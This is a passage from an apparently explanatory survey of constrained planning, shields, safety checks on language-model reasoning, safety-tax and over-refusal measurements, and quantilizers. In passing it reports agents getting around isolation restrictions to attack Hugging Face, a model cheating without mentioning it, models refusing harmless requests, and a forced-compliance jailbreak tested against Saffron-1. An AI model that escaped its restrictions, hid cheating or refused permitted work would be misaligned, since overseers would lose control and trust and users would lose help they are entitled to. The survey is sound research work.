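- Average cost without randomising: finding the best policy is NP-hard, because each choice is now all or nothing. McMahan gives an algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best reward in polynomial time. It also handles a limit that must hold in every run, but only one constraint at a time.
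- Chance constraints without randomising: finding any policy that meets the constraint can be NP-hard, and McMahan cites a proof that no efficient approximation exists in general.

One common kind of chance constraint is easier to handle. *Vulcan* (2018) points out that if a failure ends the run, planners can assign a cost of 1 to failing and 0 to everything else. The expected cost then equals the probability of failure, so linear programming can again find the best randomised policy. Constraints that limit the chance of an accumulated total becoming too high are difficult because the right action depends on what has happened so far as well as on the current state. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets policies use information about the run's history.

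### Cost limits in Monte Carlo tree search

Linear programming needs a list of all the states, which is impractical for large problems. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) needs only a simulator, and researchers have adapted it to track costs as well as rewards.

A simple adaptation removes every branch whose average cost in the simulations exceeds the budget. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, wanted a less conservative method. Early averages come from few simulations, so an unlucky result can remove a branch that is actually safe. Their algorithm, CC-POMCP, applies the Lagrangian method inside the search. It stores the average reward and average cost of each action, and it chooses actions by

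average reward − λ × average cost + exploration bonus

After each simulation, Lee and colleagues' algorithm raises λ if the action that currently looks best would exceed the budget, and lowers it otherwise. If several actions score equally well at the end, the algorithm can randomise between them.

The planner also has to update its budget after each real action, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent takes a gamble with a 50% chance of costing 10. The gamble's expected cost is 5, so it uses up the whole budget even if the agent wins. If the agent won, treated the 5 units as unspent and gambled again, the policy's expected cost would be 7.5. Kurečka and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, RAMCP, can let the budget grow in this way.

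Their own algorithm, Threshold UCT, stores the best combinations of cost and reward it has found at each point in the tree. For the vase, these would be 8 steps at a cost of 1 and 12 steps at a cost of 0. Given a budget of 0.25, the planner can calculate the 25% mixture without waiting for λ to settle. Storing and updating these combinations makes each simulation slower.

### Estimating danger before deployment

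CC-POMCP and Threshold UCT estimate costs while they plan. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) does part of this work beforehand by training a safety critic, a group of neural networks that predicts the future cost of an action. This approach assumes that designers have an accurate simulator for training the critic, but that the simulator is too slow to use during deployment. During planning, C-MCTS adds the predicted cost to the cost already incurred along a branch and removes the branch if the total exceeds the budget.

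ConstrainedZero learns to predict the probability of failure. It combines the risk of the next action, p, with the predicted risk afterwards, q, using

total risk = p + (1 − p) × q

so an immediate risk of 1% and a later risk of 2% give about 2.98%. (The full algorithm can also give later risks less weight.) At each step, the search considers only actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold. The threshold starts at the target and rises if the estimates for the actions explored exceed it, so at least one action is always available.

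### What the experiments measured

Parthasarathy and colleagues compared C-MCTS with a version of Lee and colleagues' algorithm on Rocksample, in which a rover collects valuable rocks from a grid. The cost limit applied to using a sensor that distinguishes good rocks from bad ones, so exceeding it did no physical harm. The table gives the average rewards.

| Problem | Lee and colleagues' method, 1,048,576 planning iterations | C-MCTS, 1,024 planning iterations |
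|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, 7 rocks | 13.72 | 13.93 |
| 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 9.83 | 11.00 |
| 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 5.26 | 7.14 |

C-MCTS achieved a higher reward than the planner it was compared with, using about a thousandth of the iterations. It also broke the cost limit less often, although its average cost was closer to the limit. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the critic, and each C-MCTS iteration also requires extra computation to run it. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not compare running times because one program was in Python and the other in C++.

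Kurečka and colleagues gave each algorithm the same time per decision. In one task, an agent drove through Manhattan and could accept maintenance jobs, incurring a cost of 0.1 for each job it failed to reach in time. Threshold UCT kept its average cost within the limit in about 74% of the test configurations, and it met the limit in all of them under a statistical test that allowed an excess of 0.05. CC-POMCP kept its average cost within the limit more often but earned as little as a tenth as much, because it refused almost every job.

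The slower simulations did not put Threshold UCT at a disadvantage overall. On small grids with traps, it completed 324 simulations per decision, compared with 954 for CC-POMCP and 2,580 for RAMCP, but it met the cost limit more often than CC-POMCP and earned more reward. On large grids where some cost was permitted, Threshold UCT met the limit in 80% to 100% of configurations, while RAMCP met it in at most half.

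Moss and colleagues tested ConstrainedZero on three tasks, with 100 runs each. In LightDark, an agent must stop near a target but can see its position clearly only near a light some distance away. The other two tasks were avoiding aircraft collisions and storing carbon dioxide underground without leaks. The target failure rates were 1%, 1% and 5%, respectively. Each cell in the table gives the failure rate, then the average return (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less).

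| Version | LightDark | Aircraft | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConstrainedZero | 1%; 13.07 | 0%; −0.74 | 5%; 2.62 |
| Fixed risk threshold | 66%; 27.47 | 3%; −1.00 | 69%; 6.18 |
| Choose the highest predicted return | 72%; 28.00 | 16%; −0.20 | 38%; 4.27 |
| Choose the lowest predicted risk | 80%; 0.05 | 0%; −1.62 | 0%; 0.00 |
| Trained policy without search | 1%; 12.88 | 0%; −0.86 | 6%; 2.45 |

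In LightDark, an agent that chose actions by predicted return alone earned 28.00 but failed in 72% of runs, while the full algorithm earned less than half as much and failed in 1%. Going to the light to check its position takes the agent time, which reduces the value of reaching the target. In carbon storage, the agent that always chose the lowest predicted risk caused no leaks but earned nothing.

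The fixed threshold performed much worse than the adjustable one, even though it never allowed a risk estimate above the target. One possible reason is that the formula gives every action over the threshold a score of zero. If all the available actions are over it, a slightly risky action scores the same as a very dangerous one.

Once trained, the policy did almost as well without search. But training used search throughout, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that this may require more computing resources than existing planners do. The failure rates are also uncertain. The aircraft result of no failures in 100 runs does not establish that the 1% target was met, because a true failure rate of 3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time.

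### Shielding

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any that are unsafe according to a model of the environment. The planner can use any heuristic or learned score, because the shield's checks do not depend on it.

To build a shield, designers first mark the states that are failures. They then mark any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat this until there are no more states to mark. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

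Suppose a corridor has five cells and the fifth is the top of a staircase. Cell 4 is so slippery that the robot may slide down the stairs whatever it does. The procedure marks cell 4 as unsafe because the robot has no safe action there, so the shield blocks the step from cell 3 to cell 4. A one-step lookahead check would allow that step, because standing in cell 4 is not itself a failure.

Planners with a limited horizon have the same difficulty. *Vulcan* notes that a planner can stay within its risk limit as far ahead as it looks and still reach a position from which it cannot do so later. The marking procedure avoids this by covering every state in the model, but there may be too many states for this to be practical. Under the strictest rule, the shield blocks any action that has any chance of failure, which may also leave the agent with nothing useful to do.

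A shield's guarantee holds only if the model is right. If a robot's model omits a vase, the shield would not block an action that breaks it. Designers of language-model agents seldom have a complete model of what a command will do, so they usually restrict the agent's permissions instead. This worked well in Thaman's benchmark, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around the restrictions meant to isolate them.

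### The cost estimate is also a proxy

A learned safety critic can be wrong like any other evaluator, and the search tends to find its most harmful errors. If the critic overestimates a plan's danger, the planner discards the plan and loses some reward. A plan whose danger is underestimated remains available, and the planner will choose it if it scores highest.

Suppose a planner chooses the fastest plan that the critic accepts. One plan in ten is dangerous, every dangerous plan is faster than every safe one, and the critic has a 98% chance of detecting each dangerous plan, independently of the others. If the planner compares 10 plans, one is dangerous on average, and the planner chooses a dangerous plan about 2% of the time. If it compares 1,000 plans, about 100 are dangerous, and the chance that at least one gets past the critic and is chosen rises to 87%.

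The LightDark results are consistent with this. The agent that always chose the action with the lowest predicted risk failed in 80% of runs, although it could have avoided failure by never stopping. Low predicted risk therefore did not mean low actual risk, though Moss and colleagues did not determine why, and the agent looked only one step ahead.

Parthasarathy and colleagues use the search to find where their critic underestimates cost. When C-MCTS follows a dangerous branch in the training simulator, they add the resulting costs to the critic's training data, and they repeat this until the planner stays within its cost budget. This corrects the underestimates that the planner encounters, but it may leave overestimates in place, because the planner avoids branches that the critic wrongly rates as dangerous and collects no evidence that they are safe.

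C-MCTS also discards its critic's prediction and leaves the branch open when the critic's networks disagree too much. When Parthasarathy and colleagues set a strict standard for agreement, the planner discarded most of the critic's warnings and exceeded its cost limit, but it stayed within the limit under a looser standard. Closing uncertain branches instead would protect against unfamiliar dangers but also rule out many safe, unfamiliar plans.

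Errors in the simulator also carry over to the critic trained in it. In one test, the simulator overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor by up to 32.5 percentage points. The critic learned to rely too heavily on the sensor, and the rover exceeded its limit on measurements more often than when the critic was trained in a more accurate simulator. But small errors can be harmless. In a grid where wind could push the agent into unsafe cells, C-MCTS avoided every unsafe cell even though the simulator set the chance of a gust at 25% instead of the true 30%. Lee and colleagues' method, which planned with a model that had no wind, took the windy route and entered unsafe cells.

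## Safety checks in language-model reasoning and what they cost

Nobody can list every sentence that might help someone do harm, so a language model can't have a shield like a planner's. Instead, the same model or another one usually classifies text as safe or harmful, and it can miss harmful text or flag harmless text. Checks also use computation, and training a model to be safe can make it worse at unrelated tasks.

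### Where a check can act

A check can examine the request, each reasoning step, the branches of a search or the final answer. The table shows how much computation the checks need in an invented example, with a request of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) and a response of 2,000 tokens in 20 steps. The checks use a guard model, which is trained to judge safety. It is an eighth the size of the main model, so it needs about an eighth of the computation per token.

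| Check on | What it can catch | What it misses | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Openly harmful requests, before the model writes anything | Harmful answers to innocent-looking requests | Under 1% |
| Each reasoning step | A harmful plan as it forms | Plans the model does not write down | 13% if the guard stores its earlier work, 144% if it rereads everything at each step |
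| Branches of a search | Unsafe reasoning, while a safer line is still available | Branches the guard wrongly rates as safe, which the search then favours | About 800% for eight complete branches |
| The final answer | Harm in what the user receives | Harmful reasoning that the user can also read, and anything an agent has already done | 13% |

Checking only a model's answer can miss many problems in its reasoning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a benchmark that rates both. DeepSeek-R1 gave safe answers 94.6% of the time, but its reasoning met the benchmark's standard only 38.0% of the time. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 99.0% and 48.9%.

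Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeRBench* that models answering cybersecurity questions often recognised that the user was planning an attack and still gave usable instructions. A check on each reasoning step could have stopped the response once the model recognised the plan.

### Training a model to reason about safety rules

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, makes the check part of the model's own reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, reproduced a simplified version with two open reasoning models:

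1. They prepared written policies for eight categories of request, with definitions and examples of what to allow and what to refuse.
2. They gave a model harmful requests along with the policies, and asked it to reason about whether to refuse.
3. They kept the responses that ended in a refusal.
4. They trained the model on the requests and responses, so that it would learn to reason about the rules without having them in front of it.

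Zhang and colleagues scored the models' responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means the response gave no harmful help. For a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, the score on plainly worded requests rose from 0.56 to 0.98. On two sets of requests, each with a different way of disguising the purpose, it rose only from 0.30 to 0.58 and from 0.36 to 0.59. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems barely changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the remaining weakness may come from limited reasoning ability, a lack of complex examples or the absence of reinforcement learning, so their results may understate what OpenAI's own version can do.

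After training, this method needs no second model, but the model must write out its safety reasoning in every response. Later work kept the idea but changed the training. STAR-1, for example, is a dataset of policy-based reasoning filtered for quality.

Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², uses reinforcement learning with GPT-4o as the grader. It gives separate rewards for assessing the risk in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and being useful. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a single reward for safe responses, 97% to 99% of its answers were safe, but only 27% to 46% of its reasoning met the standard. With the separate rewards, 99% of its answers were safe and 78% of its reasoning met the standard. Some of that improvement may be superficial, because a model whose reasoning is graded during training can learn to write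 reasoning that only looks safe, much as OpenAI's model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

### STAIR: tree search for safety and helpfulness

STAIR uses Monte Carlo tree search to produce training data, so most of its cost comes before anyone uses the model. Zhang and colleagues began with two ordinary chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters:

1. GPT-4o rewrote almost 20,000 responses as a series of reasoning steps followed by an answer, and the researchers trained the model to write in this format.
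2. For each new training prompt, the model ran a tree search in which every node was a reasoning step. It proposed four possible next steps at a time, completed an answer, and rated that answer for safety and helpfulness. The search budget was 200 rounds per prompt.
3. The researchers paired steps that continued the same partial solution but had clearly different average scores, and trained the model to prefer the better one. They repeated the search and the training twice more with the improved model.

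The score for each answer was

reward = S × H + 2S

where S is the safety rating and H is the helpfulness rating, both between −1 and 1. The model rated each answer as either safe (S = 1) or unsafe (S = −1). A safe answer therefore scores 3 if it is as helpful as possible and 1 if it is useless. An unsafe answer scores −1 if it is useless and −3 if it is very helpful, because clear instructions for doing harm are worse than vague ones.

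Every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one, but the search compares branches by their average scores. A branch where 80% of the answers score 3 and 20% score −3 averages 1.8, so the search would prefer it to a branch that always ends in a refusal worth 1. The formula therefore works like a penalty rather than a hard constraint in a planner. The formula also depends on the model's own judgement. If the model mistakes a detailed harmful answer for a safe one, the answer scores 3 instead of −3.

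The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Safety is the average score on the two kinds of disguised request, and the win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's responses to GPT-4's on ordinary requests.

| Version | Safety | Win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| Original, told to reason step by step | 0.38 | 22.0% | 87.1% |
| Trained directly on example responses | 0.47 | 9.2% | 72.0% |
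| SACPO, an earlier method for balancing the two aims | 0.73 | 20.4% | 86.5% |
| STAIR, after the first stage | 0.65 | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| STAIR, complete | 0.88 | 38.7% | 87.6% |

STAIR improved both safety and usefulness, but a good part of both gains came from the reasoning format, before any tree search. Repeating the search with an improved model also increased safety. Three rounds reached a safety score of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for a single round that used all the prompts.

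With about 10,000 prompts per round, three rounds at the full search budget require the model to complete and rate roughly 6 million answers. Zhang and colleagues then used the search trees to train a process reward model (PRM) to guide search when the model is in use. Beam search with this PRM raised the safety score from 0.88 to 0.94 and the win rate by more than three points. It generated up to about eight times as much text as a single response, and running the PRM, which is as large as the model itself, takes additional computation.

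### Saffron-1: searching for a safe response

Saffron-1 runs a search every time a user sends a request. In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to protect an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from an attack that forces the response to begin by complying with a harmful request. A 1-billion-parameter guard model guided the search, which had to steer the rest of the response back to safety.

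Ordinary tree search was inefficient because it ran the guard so often. Suppose a beam search keeps eight partial responses, considers four possible next tokens for each, and writes 32 tokens. A guard that scores one candidate at a time must run 8 × 4 × 32 = 1,024 times. Best-of-8 runs it eight times, once for each finished response.

Qiu and colleagues retrained the guard to score every possible next token in a single run. Each step of the search then works as follows:

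1. The language model lists the likely next tokens for each partial response.
2. The guard reads each partial response once and scores all of its possible continuations.
3. The search rules out tokens that were absent from the guard's training data, because the guard's scores for them are unreliable.
4. The search keeps the continuations with the highest scores.

In the example, this reduces guard runs from 1,024 to 256. The program also saves computation by storing its work on text that several partial responses share. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on two sets of harmful requests when every search method had the same computing budget.

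| Method | Ai2 Refusals | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| MCTS | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 lowered the attack success rate to around 40% with about a third of the computation that best-of-N needed. Further reductions took much more computation. Widening the beam from 16 partial responses to 64 lowered the rate on HEx-PHI only from 49.7% to 33.6%.

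The responses in these tests had at most 32 new tokens, so the results do not show whether longer responses would stay safe. Qiu and colleagues gave selected examples of useful responses, such as one that directed a user in distress to professional help, but did not measure usefulness on harmless requests. The method protects a model only when the provider runs it, because anyone with a copy of the model can leave out the search.

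### Whether more reasoning makes models safer

STAIR and Saffron-1 both became safer with more computation, but a model that reasons at greater length without such guidance may not. Gao and colleagues put 1,128 harmful questions to 19 reasoning models. GPT-4o divided each model's reasoning into short passages and labelled what each one did, such as inferring the user's intent or giving harmful content. Ten measures of the reasoning and the answer made up an overall safety score out of 100. These are the results for six models in the Qwen3 series:

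| Parameters | Overall safety | Responses without an explicit refusal | Risk in the answer (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.1 | 99.2% | 65.4 |
| 4 billion | 64.6 | 54.0% | 11.0 |
| 14 billion | 71.0 | 59.5% | 5.8 |
| 30 billion | 76.4 | 29.5% | 3.2 |
| 32 billion | 69.8 | 46.2% | 4.3 |
| 235 billion | 54.0 | 79.6% | 20.7 |

Safety improved with size up to about 30 billion parameters, but the largest model did much worse. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "always-help" tendency, because the model often treated malicious questions as if they had a legitimate purpose. However, the evidence for this decline comes from only one model. In the DeepSeek-R1 series, safety rose with every increase in size from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

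Users can turn written reasoning on or off in Qwen3 models, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. Gao and colleagues found that reasoning made the smallest and largest models riskier and the mid-sized models safer. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about the mid-sized models. They used 300 malicious requests and counted a response as misaligned if GPT-4.1 rated its harmful compliance at least 3 out of 5.

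| Qwen3 model | Misaligned without reasoning | Misaligned with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| 8 billion | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| 30 billion | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| 32 billion | 7.6% | 23.1% |

The studies used different questions and different measures, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. SafeRBench scores the average risk of a model's answers, while Yan and colleagues counted the answers above a risk threshold. Reasoning could lower the average and still raise the count. Suppose that without reasoning, all 100 of a model's answers have a risk of 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, and that with reasoning, 80 have a risk of 0 and 20 have a risk of 3. The average risk falls from 1 to 0.6, but the share of highly dangerous answers rises from 0% to 20%. Neither study applied its measure to the other's questions, so it is untested whether the measures explain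 the disagreement.

Yan and colleagues call the effect reasoning-induced misalignment, and they also found it after training eight models on GSM8K, which contains nothing harmful. The misalignment rate rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Training on the same questions with a simple copying task had almost no effect.

The style of reasoning mattered more than its length. Yan and colleagues edited long solutions to include habits that save effort, such as confirming a first guess without re-examining it. Training on these solutions raised misalignment by about 15 points on average. Misalignment fell in five of the eight models after training on solutions of similar length without those habits, but rose by 29 points in another.

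Other evidence suggests that reasoning can make models safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. It credits their reasoning and self-reflection, but the models also differed in their safety training, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The STAIR results partly separate the effects of reasoning and safety training. Telling the original Llama model to reason step by step did not make it safer, but training it to reason about risks did. Reasoning seems to help when the model has been trained to use it to judge the request, and can hurt when the model uses it only to work out how to comply.

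### The safety tax

Safety training can reduce a model's accuracy on tasks unrelated to safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with one of two kinds of response. The DirectRefusal responses had short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and the SafeChain responses had long reasoning. The table shows average accuracy across three mathematics and science benchmarks.

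| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model became less accurate than it had been before it was trained to reason. The computation was minor by comparison, taking 10 minutes on eight processors for DirectRefusal and 15 minutes for SafeChain.

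Safety training can reduce a model's accuracy without making it safer. Training LIMO, another reasoning model, on SafeChain reduced its accuracy on a science benchmark by 8 points, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss and notes that existing remedies had reduced it but not eliminated it. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Xie, Huang and colleagues suspected that much of this loss came from training a model on text in another model's style. They had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them, and kept the original wherever the rewrite was too long or turned into commentary on the task. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter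 version of s1.1, whose accuracy before safety training was 57.8%.

| Safety examples | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, rewritten | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

Safety scores on three benchmarks stayed the same or fell by up to about 3 points. But safety results vary between benchmarks. The model trained on R1-ACT responded safely to 98.4% of the requests in those three benchmarks but gave harmful answers to 40% of the questions in a fourth.

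Sun and colleagues tried to remove the conflict from the training process itself. At each step, their program calculates a change to the parameters that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two point in conflicting directions, so that their dot product s · r is negative, it replaces s with

s − (s · r / r · r) × r

With two parameters, s = (−1, 2) and r = (1, 0) conflict over the first parameter. The formula changes s to (0, 2), keeping the part that does not oppose reasoning. Sun and colleagues proved that this prevents any loss when the steps are very small, but larger steps can still cause some loss.

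For a 7-billion-parameter model, average safety rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average accuracy on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%. The same model's score on one coding benchmark fell more sharply, from 39.8% to 33.7%. A 14-billion-parameter model became slightly more accurate.

Sun and colleagues claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax, but they also trained their models on mathematics and code, which could have offset a loss in reasoning ability. Comparing these models with ones trained only on the mathematics and code would show whether safety training still reduced their reasoning ability. The method also needs far more computation than Huang and colleagues' training did. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, it took 500 training steps on 1,024 processors.

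### Wrongful refusals

Sun and colleagues measured how often 7-billion-parameter models comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Mathematics benchmarks do not measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, and neither do tests made up only of harmful requests, such as SafeRBench, where a model could keep its risk scores low by refusing everything. Sun and colleagues' wrongful refusal rates come from three sets of harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones, so the rates are higher than a typical user would see.

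| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| R1-ACT | 49% | 79% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |
| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 48% | 99% |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22% | 96% |

Some methods do worse than others on both safety and wrongful refusals. R1-ACT refused more harmless requests than STAR-1 and handled fewer harmful ones safely. Adding harmless examples to the training data for SAVeR² more than halved wrongful refusals but allowed somewhat more harm.

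Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and 5% of the harmless ones, or 495, resemble harmful ones. At the rates in the table, adding the harmless examples would prevent about 125 wrongful refusals and allow about three more harmful answers. For a homework assistant, that may be a clear improvement. If the three extra answers could help someone build a weapon, the developer might prefer the version that refuses more often.

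## Limiting how hard a system optimises its score

Constraints and safety checks miss some harmful plans and answers, either because nobody foresaw them or because a classifier labelled them safe. Since the evaluator will also sometimes be wrong, the methods in this section limit how far its scores can move the system away from its ordinary behaviour, so that a serious scoring error does less damage.

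### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. A maximiser takes the action with the highest proxy score. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people would take, ranks the actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it behaves more and more like a maximiser.

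A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never picks anything from the bottom 99%. The actions in the top 1% must now share all the probability, so each becomes 100 times as likely as before. In general, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves,

probability of an action ≤ its base probability / q

Expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times the harm it does. If harm is never negative, raising every probability by at most a factor of 1/q raises the sum by at most the same factor:

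expected harm ≤ expected harm of the base distribution / q

If one action in a million in the base distribution causes a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a disaster in at most one decision in 10,000. This limit holds even if the evaluator gives disastrous actions the highest scores, and nobody has to know which actions are disastrous. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the optimal strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

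The bound can be exact. In the earlier delivery example, where one plan in 200 was a harmful shortcut that beat every harmless plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose a shortcut 5% of the time, which is ten times the base rate. With q = 0.005, it would choose a shortcut every time.

### Best-of-N obeys the same bound

Best-of-N can return a harmful answer only if at least one of its N samples is harmful. The chance of that is at most N times the chance for a single sample, which is the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. For example, if a single sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, best-of-100 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of returning a harmful answer.

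The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every answer in the top 1% by 100. Best-of-100 does this only for answers at the very top, and multiplies the probability of an answer at the 99th percentile by about 37.

A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers and returning one of the best ten at random. Drawing 100,000 answers and picking at random from the best 1,000 would follow the ranking more closely without weakening the bound, whereas every extra sample in best-of-N weakens it.

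### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound on harm is useful only if the base distribution rarely produces harmful actions. If one in 100 actions drawn from it is harmful, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do harm every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in designing agents, asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. It also cautions that lowering q can appear to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

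The risk accumulates with repeated decisions. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster could reach 63%, compared with 1% under the base distribution. The increase in risk is even greater if the decisions combine. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps in a row, each with a base probability of 1 in 100. The base distribution produces the whole sequence once in a million attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.01 could take all three steps every time. Quantilizing whole plans instead would keep the limit on the probability of disaster at one in 10,000, but the agent would need a base distribution over whole plans.

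A quantilizer is also unlikely to choose a rare good plan, because the bound applies to every action. If one plan in a million would solve a problem no one has solved, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it on each attempt.

Carey notes that the guarantee depends on the assumption that what the proxy leaves out can make an action much worse than its score but not much better. Suppose half the base actions do 100 units of unmeasured harm and half do 100 units of unmeasured good. These effects average to zero across the base distribution, but the top-scoring actions might all be harmful. If the unmeasured effects have no upper or lower limit, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee.

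A system under such a limit might also build another system without one. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI's partial answer is that handing the task to a maximiser would be a bizarre action under a suitable base distribution, so the quantilizer would rarely do it. That answer is weaker if the base distribution imitates programmers, who run optimisation software every day.

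Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using neural networks trained to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In one task, Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, while the true value depended on how far and how long it moved. An agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. But imitating all the demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilizing in two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations.

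### Soft best-of-N

Best-of-N always returns the top answer, even if its lead over the second is tiny. Soft best-of-N, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, makes a weighted random choice instead:

1. Draw N answers from the base distribution.
2. Score each one.
3. Return one at random, with a probability proportional to e^(score/T).

T is a temperature that the user sets. Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. At T = 0.1, the method returns them with probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. At T = 1, the probabilities are about 39%, 35% and 26%. As T approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-N, and at very high temperatures the scores have almost no effect.

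Soft best-of-N approximates the tilted distribution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its base probability times e^(score/T). No other distribution achieves a higher average proxy score for the same KL divergence from the base distribution. Computing it directly would require summing over every possible answer, whereas soft best-of-N needs only samples. For scores between 0 and 1, by the paper's bound, 64 samples bring it within about 0.02 nats of the tilted distribution at T = 0.5. At T = 0.1, the bound is 86 nats, which is too loose to be useful.

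Temperature also limits harm the way q does. If scores lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N makes no answer more than e^(1/T) times as likely as before, however many samples it draws. This limit is a factor of 7.4 at T = 0.5 and about 22,000 at T = 0.1. At T = 0.1, the limit of a factor of N is therefore tighter for any ordinary number of samples.

### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and T, that the user has to choose together. Khalaf and colleagues proposed Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. With μ = 3 it draws four samples on average, but about 5% of the time it draws a single answer and returns it without any selection, and about 3% of the time it draws eight or more.

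Mixing small and large searches in this way comes very close to the tilted distribution. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is never more than 0.007 nats above that of the tilted distribution with the same average score. But the tilted distribution is optimal only for the proxy score. The true value still rises and then falls as μ increases, as it does with best-of-N, so the user has to decide how large to make μ.

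### Finding the stopping point

HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the hacking threshold, the setting at which the expected true value peaks. For best-of-N it works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of answers and obtain both a proxy score and a true value for each. The true value could come from people or from a judge model that is too expensive for everyday use.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile, u.
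3. For a given N, work out how much a slightly larger N would raise or lower the chance of returning an answer at each percentile. This weight is N u^(N−1) × (1/N + log u), which is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones.
4. Multiply each answer's true value by its weight and add up the results. The sum estimates whether the expected true value is rising or falling.
5. Find the N at which the sum is zero, and round it to a whole number.

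For the evaluator described earlier, which fails above the 95th percentile, the sum reaches zero at N = 3.94. This rounds to 4, the best value in the earlier table. For soft best-of-N, the rule amounts to lowering the temperature until the scores of the answers the program returns no longer correlate with their quality.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this in their experiment with a proxy reversed at the top of its range. When the reversal affected the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-N when each used about 50 or more samples.

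HedgeTune can't correct for a failure that its calibration data miss. If the evaluator overrates one answer in 1,000, a calibration set of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no overrated answers. The estimated true value might then keep rising with N, and HedgeTune would recommend more selection when it is dangerous. HedgeTune also assumes that true value has a single peak as selection increases, which may not hold for a trained verifier. A setting that suits the calibration prompts on average may also be wrong for a particular question.

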